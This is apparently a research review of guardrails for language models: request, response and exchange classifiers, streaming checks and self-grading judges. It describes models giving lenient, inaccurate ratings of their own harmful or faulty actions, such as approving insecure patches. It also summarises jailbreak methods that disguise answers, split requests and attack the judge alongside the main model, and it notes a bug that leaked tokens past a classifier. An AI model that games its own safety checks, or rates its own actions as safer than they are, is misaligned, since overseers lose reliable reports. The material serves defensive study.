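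There is some disagreement about how much context a post-check needs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) argues that the evidence of harm is usually in the response itself, and finds that reasoning about subtle intent helps when judging requests but not when judging responses. The argument is plausible for ordinary traffic, where dangerous instructions look dangerous, but weaker when the user is trying to disguise the answer.

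### Anthropic's change from two classifiers to one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic tested against people trying to get around it. One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer. The system guards mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models produced the training examples, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden topics called a constitution. The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because the classifiers have to learn that explaining school chemistry is acceptable.

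The output classifier read the answer without the request, so it could miss a harmful answer that made sense only alongside the question. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block any request that tried to set up a code or otherwise obtain such an answer. The input classifier therefore had to recognise these attempts before the model answered.

In an early test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, a model guarded by the new version refused over 95% of jailbreak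 attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further attacks exposed. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through a longer harmless text and having the model put it back together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without the request. The model does worse work when it also has to handle a disguise. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 49% and 32% under two such attacks. The difference between those two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, because an attacker might find a disguise that lowers the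 model's performance even less.

A single exchange classifier replaced the two separate classifiers. It first checked the request alone, as a pre-check would, then checked the growing answer together with the request while the main model wrote. It was the existing input classifier applied to the whole exchange, with no special training. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

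Paid attackers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Result | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Rate per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
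| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

Part of the fall from 13 vulnerabilities to 2 is because the exchange classifier faced only a third as many queries. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery was independent of the others, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would happen about one time in four. A later Anthropic system that runs two exchange classifiers in sequence had almost the same rate, with 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, so the improvement is less likely to be luck. The 100 hours come from a single attack.

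The guarded model and the size of the classifier changed along with the design. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because earlier work found that the strength of the classifier mainly determines the strength of the system. The difference in size is harder to dismiss, because the older output classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier and some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model rather than from including the request. Comparing an answer-only classifier with an exchange classifier of the same size would separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

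Even so, the results fit the reason for the change. A disguised answer is the clearest case where an answer-only check lacks the information it needs, and a better model can't fully make up for the missing text.

### The latest message or the whole conversation

An exchange check that receives only the latest question and answer can't tell apart the two users at the cliff. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes several ways a conversation can become harmful while each message looks acceptable. A user can split a forbidden procedure into harmless technical questions, collect facts about a person that identify them only in combination, or keep rewording a request until the model stops refusing. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies image generators that draw a hateful story one inoffensive panel at a time, and recommends that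 the provider keep the requests in order and judge their combined meaning before drawing the next panel.

Pramod and colleagues measured how much it helps to check the whole conversation. They took 582 harmful tasks for agents, each split into three to thirteen innocuous requests, and had a model play out the conversations. They then used Gemma 4, an open model, to score the conversations for signs of harm. With a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations, checking only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful ones, while checking the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

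Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the overall goal. By that standard, the check with the full history often flagged too early. Its first flag was well timed in only 17% of the harmful conversations, compared with 33% for the check on the latest message. When they kept the full history as context but told the checker to rate only the agent's current action, the figure rose to 43%, and the check still caught 94% of the harmful conversations. Some developers would welcome early flags, since many of them fell on preparations for the harmful act, but they also interrupt users before the agent has done anything wrong.

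High scores for detecting harmful conversations can be misleading. In CoSafe, a set of 1,800 test conversations, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has only one. Mishra and colleagues point out that a program could classify them all correctly by counting messages. They assembled a fairer set of 972 conversations written by people, all with three user messages, and gave the full transcripts to two guard models. The smallest Qwen3Guard ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both had been nearly perfect on artificial conversations. The harmful and harmless conversations in the fairer set came from different collections, so differences in style may still have helped the guard models. Even so, the gap between the two models shows that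 a check given the whole conversation won't necessarily use it well.

Checking the whole conversation also takes more compute as the conversation grows. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a check on only the latest turn processes 2,000 tokens over ten turns. A check that starts from the beginning each time processes 200, then 400, and so on up to 2,000, for a total of 11,000. Storing the work done on earlier turns can avoid much of the repetition.

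The checks also depend on which earlier messages the program keeps. Leaving blocked messages out of the conversation, as OpenAI advises, stops the main model from reading them again, but it can hide evidence from the checks. If the pre-check blocks the question about pushing someone off the cliff and the program deletes it, a later check receives only an innocent-looking question about rocks. The program can avoid this by keeping a separate record for the checks, but a record of one conversation won't help if the user asks the second question in a new one.

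### Judging an unfinished answer

If a post-check needs the complete answer, the user sees nothing until the answer has been generated and checked. The shop's customer would wait three and a half seconds, when the first words could have appeared almost at once. The alternative is to check the answer while it is still incomplete.

A check that reads an incomplete answer can block a safe answer or pass a harmful one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a check that stops a text at the word "overdose" although the text is about preventing one. The safe answer to the paracetamol question could be blocked for the same reason. An answer can also begin harmlessly and become harmful after the user has read most of it.

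Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Judgment to Interference* that guard models trained on complete answers do worse on partial ones. They trained a monitor on labels for both individual tokens and whole answers. The monitor read only the first 18% of the tokens, on average, and was about as accurate as a check on complete answers.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, checks both the request and each token of the answer. When the user sends a message, the program passes it to the guard model and the main model together, and the guard model classifies the request. The program then forwards each token of the answer as the main model produces it, and the guard model labels that token safe, controversial or unsafe. The guard model keeps its reading of the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again. An answer is flagged only when two tokens in a row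 are labeled controversial or unsafe, which prevents a single odd word from stopping a harmless reply.

To train this model, the Qwen Team needed to know where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answers off at successive tokens and had several language models continue from each cut. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the cut counted as a possible starting point. But a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so another model also judged the fragment on its own. The team marked the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harmful part.

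The Qwen Team put the cost in accuracy at about two F1 points. For answers, the difference between the ordinary version and the streaming version ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 points:

| Answers tested | Smallest model: complete → streaming | Middle model: complete → streaming | Largest model: complete → streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 → 79.2 | 83.7 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 81.1 |
| Chinese | 84.9 → 81.9 | 87.3 → 84.9 | 87.1 → 85.0 |
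| Many languages | 74.2 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 75.5 | 77.6 → 75.8 |

The guard model's timing was good on ordinary answers. Annotators marked the sentence where the trouble began in 813 harmful or controversial answers, and the model's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. When the text included a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which are long and untidy, the guard model detected the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The Qwen Team had removed answers on which annotators disagreed, so the rest were probably easier than average.

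A small loss in F1 can hide a larger change in the kind of error. When Wang and colleagues protected GPT-4o with the smallest Qwen3Guard models, the system refused 28% of harmless requests with the streaming version and 17% with the version that read the request and the complete answer. Jailbreaks succeeded 17% of the time with the streaming version and 30% with the other. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-R1. In this test, the streaming version behaved like a check with a lower threshold for flagging content. One likely reason is that it can flag the answer at every token, and a single flag ends the answer.

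Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these false alarms by adding a second check. When the streaming check flags a token, another copy of the guard model predicts how the answer will continue and uses that prediction to classify the fragment. The program stops the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. Together with some further training of the streaming check, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 28% to 7% with GPT-4o, and successful jailbreaks from 17% to 13%. However, the main model keeps writing while the second check runs, so the program must either hold back the new text or show it to the user before the check finishes.

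Checking at natural breaks is a compromise between checking every token and checking only the whole answer. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs the guard model at the end of each claim, which it locates from signs such as a full stop or a new line. If the guard model rates a claim as too risky, the program goes back to the end of the previous claim and the main model writes a different one. The user can still get a useful answer instead of a refusal if the program has not yet displayed the rejected claim.

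Kang and colleagues prove that their basic method produces the same range of answers as generating complete answers and discarding the unsafe ones. The proof assumes that if the guard model judges the opening of an answer unsafe, it will also judge the complete answer unsafe. An answer that repeats a dangerous myth about paracetamol and then corrects it may break that assumption. The program would then remove the myth before the main model reached the correction.

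Stopping an answer partway through doesn't take back the text already sent. During the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

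## The case for letting a model grade its own output

Any general model that can follow instructions can act as the judge in these checks, and the main model is the one closest to hand. In self-grading, the program usually opens a new conversation, pastes in the draft and asks the model that wrote it whether it breaks the rules. This looks odd, because a model that can recognise a bad answer should not have written it. The case for doing it anyway has four premises:

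- Recognising harm is easier than avoiding it while answering.
- A fresh context, which is a new conversation containing only the material under review, removes the pressure that produced the bad answer.
- The model already knows the policy.
- The developer doesn't have to train or host another model.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Jason Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), applied the same principle much more widely. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Leike also cites NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes 1,000 hours or more, and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree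 on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. (That is less impressive than it sounds. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.)

The principle that judging is easier than producing has exceptions. Leike points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Writing a program that stops is also easy, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. Leike also warns that material designed to deceive an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary material. This is a serious problem for guardrails, because people who write jailbreaks are often trying to deceive whatever reads them.

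In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared how well models recognise harmful requests with how well they resist them. They disguised harmful requests with a known jailbreak method to make 500 test items, then tested whether seven models would answer each request and whether they could identify it as harmful. Nearly all the models answered many requests that they had the ability to recognise as harmful. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, identified every request as harmful but resisted only 21% of them. The seven models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the gap had not disappeared by 2025.

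Ding and colleagues also tested two smaller models against four jailbreak methods. Their figures imply the following split:

| Model | Recognised the request as harmful | Resisted it when answering | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 66% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 19% | 19% |

If a program had blocked every request that the model recognised as an attack, the attacks' success rate would have fallen from 34% to 13% with Llama and from 81% to 19% with Qwen. Llama was only slightly better at recognising attacks than at resisting them, but the check would still have helped because Llama recognised many of the attacks it failed to resist.

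These results are more direct evidence for letting a model screen requests before answering than for letting it grade its own answers, because the models judged only requests. All 500 items were harmful, so Qwen2.5-72B's perfect score doesn't measure how often it flags harmless requests.

Models show a similar gap between confirming facts and producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

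Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When a topic had very little coverage, the models could neither state nor confirm a fact. With more coverage they could confirm facts they couldn't state, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. Checking its own facts therefore helps a model most on subjects it half knows. But judging harm is a different task from recalling a fact, so these results support self-grading in a guardrail only indirectly.

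### What a fresh context changes

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes how jailbreaks can exploit this. If an answer to a harmful request begins with an enthusiastic "Absolutely!", the model tends to continue in the same tone. A model judging the answer in a new conversation has no such opening to continue. It only has to write "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer is harmful, and either word is a helpful reply.

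The new conversation also doesn't have to mention who wrote the text. This avoids one source of leniency, because models tend to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own.

A fresh context is less useful if the attacker's words get into it. An exchange check reads the user's request, which may contain the text that misled the main model. Leaving out the request doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can also influence what the main model writes. Phute and colleagues ran an early test of the simplest version, in which the judge reads only the answer.

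### LLM Self Defense

Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 benign responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They then gave every response to a new instance of the model that wrote it and to the other model, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the text contained harmful content. The prompt didn't define "harmful" or give examples.

They also varied the order of the prompt. In one version the judge read the question and then the text, and in the other it read the text first:

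| Judge | Model that wrote the text | Accuracy: question first → text first | Harmful texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% → 99% | 96% → 98% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% → 94.6% | 96% → 98% | 42% → 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% → 81.8% | 100% → 100% | 80% → 38% |

The order made a large difference to Llama 2, almost entirely by changing the number of false alarms. With the question first, it flagged harmless answers to prompts such as "Steps to open a spreadsheet". Phute and colleagues suggest that the question primed the model to look for harm before it had read the answer. For GPT-3.5, the improvement from 98% to 99% amounts to one response, so question order may matter mainly for weaker judges. A developer can easily test both orders at no extra cost.

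The table shows little sign that either model favoured its own writing. Each judge caught all 50 harmful responses from the other model and 49 of its own 50. Larger comparisons can test this better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studies models that check solutions to problems, and reports separate results for solutions from the same model, related models and unrelated models.

Phute and colleagues concluded that self-checking reduced the success of attacks to "virtually 0", but their experiment was too small and too easy to support that. With one miss in 50, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, even if the responses had been a random sample of harmful answers. The researchers instead picked explicitly harmful responses by hand, because Llama 2 often imitated the tone of a harmful answer without giving any harmful content. A judge that does well on these may do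 much worse on subtle or disguised answers.

They also read the verdicts by hand, because Llama 2 didn't always use the requested format. A live pipeline would need a parser, which could add errors. No whole number of correct verdicts out of 100 gives the reported 94.6%, so some responses may be missing from that figure. None of the attacks was designed to mislead the judge.

The even split between harmful and benign responses also makes accuracy look more useful than it would be in service. Davidson and colleagues use a measure that corrects for this in their work on facts. Suppose that a share *α* of the answers is bad. The judge's score is then

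(1 − *α*) × (share of good answers passed) + *α* × (share of bad answers blocked) − max(*α*, 1 − *α*).

The first two terms are the judge's overall accuracy. The last term is the accuracy of a judge that gives every answer the more common verdict. A useful judge has to beat 50% if half the answers are bad, and 90% if one in ten is bad.

Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful and Llama 2 judges its own answers with the text first. It would be right about 91% of the time, while a program that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, Llama 2 would catch nearly all of the 10 harmful ones but would also block about 89 harmless ones. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a developer might still accept this result if a miss could be catastrophic, though few shops would.

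### When an attack also targets the judge

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the idea against stronger attacks. They added adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd text that a search program has optimised to make a model comply, to 100 harmful requests. Three small open models, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, wrote the answers, and Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 judged them. "Self-evaluation" in the title covers all of these pairings, but only Vicuna judging Vicuna and Llama 2 judging Llama 2 are strictly self-grading.

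Without a judge, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against Vicuna and 45% of the time against Llama 2. When each model judged its own exchanges, the success rate fell to between 0% and 3%, whether the judge read the request, the answer or both. Across all the pairings, judges that read only the request let through at most 1% of the attacks, while those that read only the answer let through up to 15%.

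The same text that made Vicuna answer almost every harmful request didn't stop it from recognising those requests as harmful, which is good evidence for the fresh-context premise.

The request-only results are weaker than they look, however. Brown and colleagues also gave the judges 100 harmless requests. No judge flagged more than 2% of these without a suffix, but with an optimised suffix attached, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them and GPT-4 flagged 68%. These judges may therefore have been reacting to the strange text as much as to the harmful request. Blocking strange text is a reasonable defence against this kind of attack, but it won't stop a jailbreak written in ordinary prose.

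Brown and colleagues' scoring may also have favoured the request-only check. They counted an answer to a harmful request as harmful if it contained no refusal words, so they would have recorded a miss when a judge correctly passed a useless but harmless answer.

They then designed attacks that targeted the judge as well as the main model. Some put text aimed at both into the request. Another got the main model to include text aimed at the judge in its answer. The table gives the highest success rate for each arrangement when Vicuna judged Vicuna:

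| What the judge reads | Original attack, with judge | Attack on both, main model alone | Attack on both, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| Answer | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 57% | 49% |

Brown and colleagues point out that even these attacks succeeded less often than the original attack on an unguarded model, which worked 95% of the time. But most of that protection came from the attacks being less effective against the main model when they had to work on two calls at once, rather than from the judge's verdicts. Attacks that got past the main model usually got past the judge too, and the answer-only judge blocked none of them.

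GPT-4, a stronger judge, did better. When it read both the request and Vicuna's answer, the most successful attack worked 10% of the time, compared with 43% against Vicuna alone. But GPT-4 seems to have been tested on attacks developed against the smaller models, so this doesn't show how well it would resist an attack designed for it. Brown and colleagues also say that stronger attacks are possible.

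An attacker who knows that the same model generates and grades the output can apply anything learned about the main model to the judge. The judge may also share the main model's blind spots, even when no one attacks it. Self-grading in a fresh context therefore protects best against an attacker who doesn't know about the judge or hasn't adapted to it.

### Whether the model knows the policy

Phute and colleagues' judges recognised blatant cases with only the word "harmful" as a criterion. Using a model to check output against a company's own rules, such as the cat and dog assistant's ban on recommending breeds, assumes that the model can apply a written policy.

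Biskupski and Kleber (2026) provide some support for that version in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*. They tested 37 general models as judges on 534 items covering eight tasks, including detecting personal information, harm to a brand's reputation and successful jailbreaks. Each prompt gave criteria for the task. GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters and a few smaller ones agreed closely with human labels. The best prompt style depended heavily on the model, much as question order affected Llama 2 but had almost no effect on GPT-3.5.

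One person labelled all the items, so a judge's score partly measures agreement with that person. The judges also mostly read answers from other models. The study therefore shows that a good general model can apply written criteria, but not that it applies them equally well to its own work.

A policy that a model learned in training can go out of date, and training the model on a replacement may not remove the old one. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a replacement answer. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check a statement, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one, because they had never been taught that the old one was now wrong.

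Suppose the online shop trains its model on a 30-day returns policy and later on a 14-day policy. The model might answer customers' questions with "14 days" but still approve a draft that promises 30. Putting the current policy in the judge's prompt should make this less likely, since the judge can then compare the draft with it instead of relying on what it learned in training.

### What the developer saves

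Using an existing model as the grader saves the work of collecting labelled examples and training a classifier. It can also be quick. Phute and colleagues use a single extra call, which they contrast with an earlier defence that increased generation time by 300% by having the model repeatedly check its text as it wrote.

A model with no special training as a judge can also do better than one that has it. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2 is a version of Llama 3 with extra training. In Brown and colleagues' original attack, when the judge read both the request and the answer, 10% to 21% of attempts got past Llama Guard 2, compared with 1% to 3% for Llama 3 itself. Brown and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the guard model worse at handling text that looks unnatural.

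Self-grading still has a running cost because the judge has to read the whole draft. If the main model is large, the developer pays large-model prices for a yes-or-no answer. A small main model costs less but may be a poor judge. Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and dropped seven that couldn't reliably return a verdict in the requested format. In the next round, Qwen2.5 7B was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer to meet their standard for accuracy.

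Content filters may also prevent a hosted model from receiving the material it is supposed to judge. Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because filters blocked inputs that seemed harmful or illegal. In a live pipeline, the same filters would block calls to the judge for many of the drafts that most need checking, and a program that fails open would release those drafts.

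### Models that tag their own answers

A developer who can train the main model can also teach it to add a verdict to each answer. *Self-Guard* (2024) describes a two-stage method. The model first learns to classify text as harmful or harmless, then learns to end each response with the matching tag. A simple program reads the tag, removes it and either releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

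Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) shorten the tag to a single token in STShield. They train the model on normal prompts and adversarial examples so that the verdict should remain correct when a jailbreak has affected the answer.

A tag takes much less compute than a separate judging call because the model has already processed the request and the answer. The model also has context that a judge shown only the answer lacks. But it does not judge in a fresh context, because the attacker's text and the answer it has just written are still in the conversation when it chooses the tag. The protection depends on training the model to judge accurately under those conditions. The program also has to hold back the whole answer until the tag arrives.

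Ding and colleagues use the model's judgement during training instead. Their model writes several answers to each request, then judges whether the request and each answer are harmful. If it judges the request harmful, a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and a harmful answer gets −1. If it judges the request safe, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The model also judges whether each safe answer is appropriate, and if it isn't, the reward changes sign. This discourages the model from refusing everything.

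After this training, none of the four jailbreak methods worked on either of the small models, although these were the same four methods used in the training. The models recognised a request as harmful and still answered it in 0% of tests, down from 21% for Llama and 62% for Qwen. A self-run pre-check would have had nothing left to catch on those attacks. The gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, which makes self-grading worthwhile, is therefore partly a sign of incomplete safety training, and a developer can narrow it. This kind of training can't correct the model's mistakes about what is harmful, because the model supplies every reward.

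### The early results on newer models

GPT-3.5's success at detecting blatant harm has held up reasonably well. Biskupski and Kleber found that larger models agreed closely with human labels, on a wider range of tasks than Phute and colleagues used. Llama 2's 94.6% is a poor guide to other small models, since most of those in the newer study failed a fairly modest test. The claim that self-checking reduces attacks to almost nothing has held up least well.

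In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested self-examination and four other lightweight defences on ten open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, taking many of their attacks from online communities. The defences stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts that surrounded the harmful request with extended reasoning consistently got past them. Larger judges might have done better. But a small organisation that can't afford a separate guard might choose a model of this size, and the lower cost of self-examination is most attractive in such cases.

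## Why a model can be lenient with its own output

A program can ask a model to grade its draft in the same conversation by adding a question such as "Is that answer safe to send?" This is simpler to build and usually cheaper than opening a new conversation, but models tend to grade more leniently this way. Researchers have described three effects that can make a model lenient with its own work. They are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

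Suppose the shop accepts returns within 14 days, and its assistant drafts a reply that promises a customer 30:

| Effect | What the assistant does | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Picks its own draft over a correct one from another model | Its verdicts on its own text and on text from elsewhere |
| Self-correction blind spot | Carries on without correcting "30 days", though it would correct a customer who wrote the same thing | How often it corrects one error in its own reply and in a user's message |
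| Self-attribution bias | Approves the draft just after writing it, but rejects the same draft in a new conversation | Its ratings of one text in different places |

### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare pairs of unlabelled news summaries, one written by the judge and the other by another model or a person. If two models agreed about the quality of each other's summaries, their average confidence that their own were better would add up to 100%, such as 60% for one and 40% for the other. The total was above 100% for every two models, so at least one of them was favouring its own summaries.

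One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries increased as their recognition improved.

A model may also favour its own output because the text is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and about equally whether or not they had written the answers themselves. On this account, a model prefers any text that resembles its own writing, even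 if another model wrote it.

GPT-4 showed the strongest bias in that experiment. Its judgments matched people's 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether familiarity explained its bias.

A judge's ordinary mistakes can also look like favouritism. If a judge can't answer a question, it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

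*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how models ranked their own answers with how other models ranked the same answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. If a model ranked its own answer second and the other seven ranked it fourth on average, the bias was 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places, with an average of 1.22.

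Some of this leniency may come from consistency rather than favouritism, because a model that has learned something wrong about a treatment will tend both to write it and to approve it. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know whether the models or their rivals judged them better.

A guardrail usually scores a single draft instead of ranking several, and the scores in this experiment showed a less consistent pattern than the ranks. On a scale from 0 to 5, four models scored their own answers between 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than the other judges did, two scored them about the same and two scored them lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of its competitors' answers. Raw scores partly reflect how strict a judge is overall, but a model that prefers its own answers won't necessarily pass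 more of its own bad drafts.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in conversations. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the conversation continues with "The answer is 3." In one version those words are part of the user's message. In the other, they are the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The size of the blind spot is

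1 − (share of own-reply errors corrected) ÷ (share of user-message errors corrected).

If a model reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's, but in only 20 when the same error was its own, its blind spot would be 75%, because its success rate fell by three quarters. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. The errors were identical in both versions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

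Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Developers train models on polished answers, which rarely contain corrections. In five common training sets for models of this kind, the typical example had none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included self-corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training data contains many self-corrections, had little or no blind spot.

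The blind spot is therefore less of a concern in a pipeline built on a current reasoning model. Tsui also measured whether models corrected themselves without being asked, whereas a post-check directly prompts the model for a verdict.

### Self-attribution bias

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for verdicts on actions. The newest of the models dated from August 2025. The researchers kept the action fixed and varied where it appeared in the conversation.

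In one coding task, the models wrote code changes (patches) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. In another coding task, the researchers planted comments in the code with instructions to do something insecure, disguised as notes from the maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, and asked for a risk rating or a decision on whether to approve the patch. In the computer-use tasks, the models judged actions such as following a link in a scam email or forwarding confidential documents.

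Each model gave its ratings in three formats. The last column gives the results for GPT-5 rating the correctness of its own patches:

| Format | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | In the reply that the model is writing, which ends with the rating | 0.89 |
| Later turn | In the model's previous reply, after which the user asks for a rating | 0.92 |
| Fresh context | In a user's message in a new conversation | 0.99 |

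AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a judge's ratings separate good items from bad ones across all thresholds. Here, it is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5 therefore put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, about eight in a later turn, and about eleven in the same turn.

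The separation between faulty and working patches got worse because GPT-5 raised its ratings more for the faulty ones, which are the patches where a check is most useful.

In one of the tests with planted comments, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. Every patch in that test contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a miss.

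Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times less common than large shifts towards lenient ones. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports a more typical result, in which models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

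The bias did not appear for every model in every task. The tasks were also short and simple, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is after an agent has worked for hours.

### Labels and longer reasoning

Models don't seem to be lenient simply because they know the work is theirs. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate insecure patches in a fresh context. They told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For any one judge, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Putting the patch in the model's own earlier reply had a much larger effect.

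*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. The researchers had ten models choose 20 story ingredients at a time from a list of 200, so that the judges would compare choices rather than writing styles. When the prompt called a selection "your own", judges rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

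The two shifts are similar in size relative to their scales. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the feasibility rating. In the medical experiment, naming the authors reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. Labels seem to have small effects that vary with the task, and a developer can avoid them by leaving the author out of the prompt.

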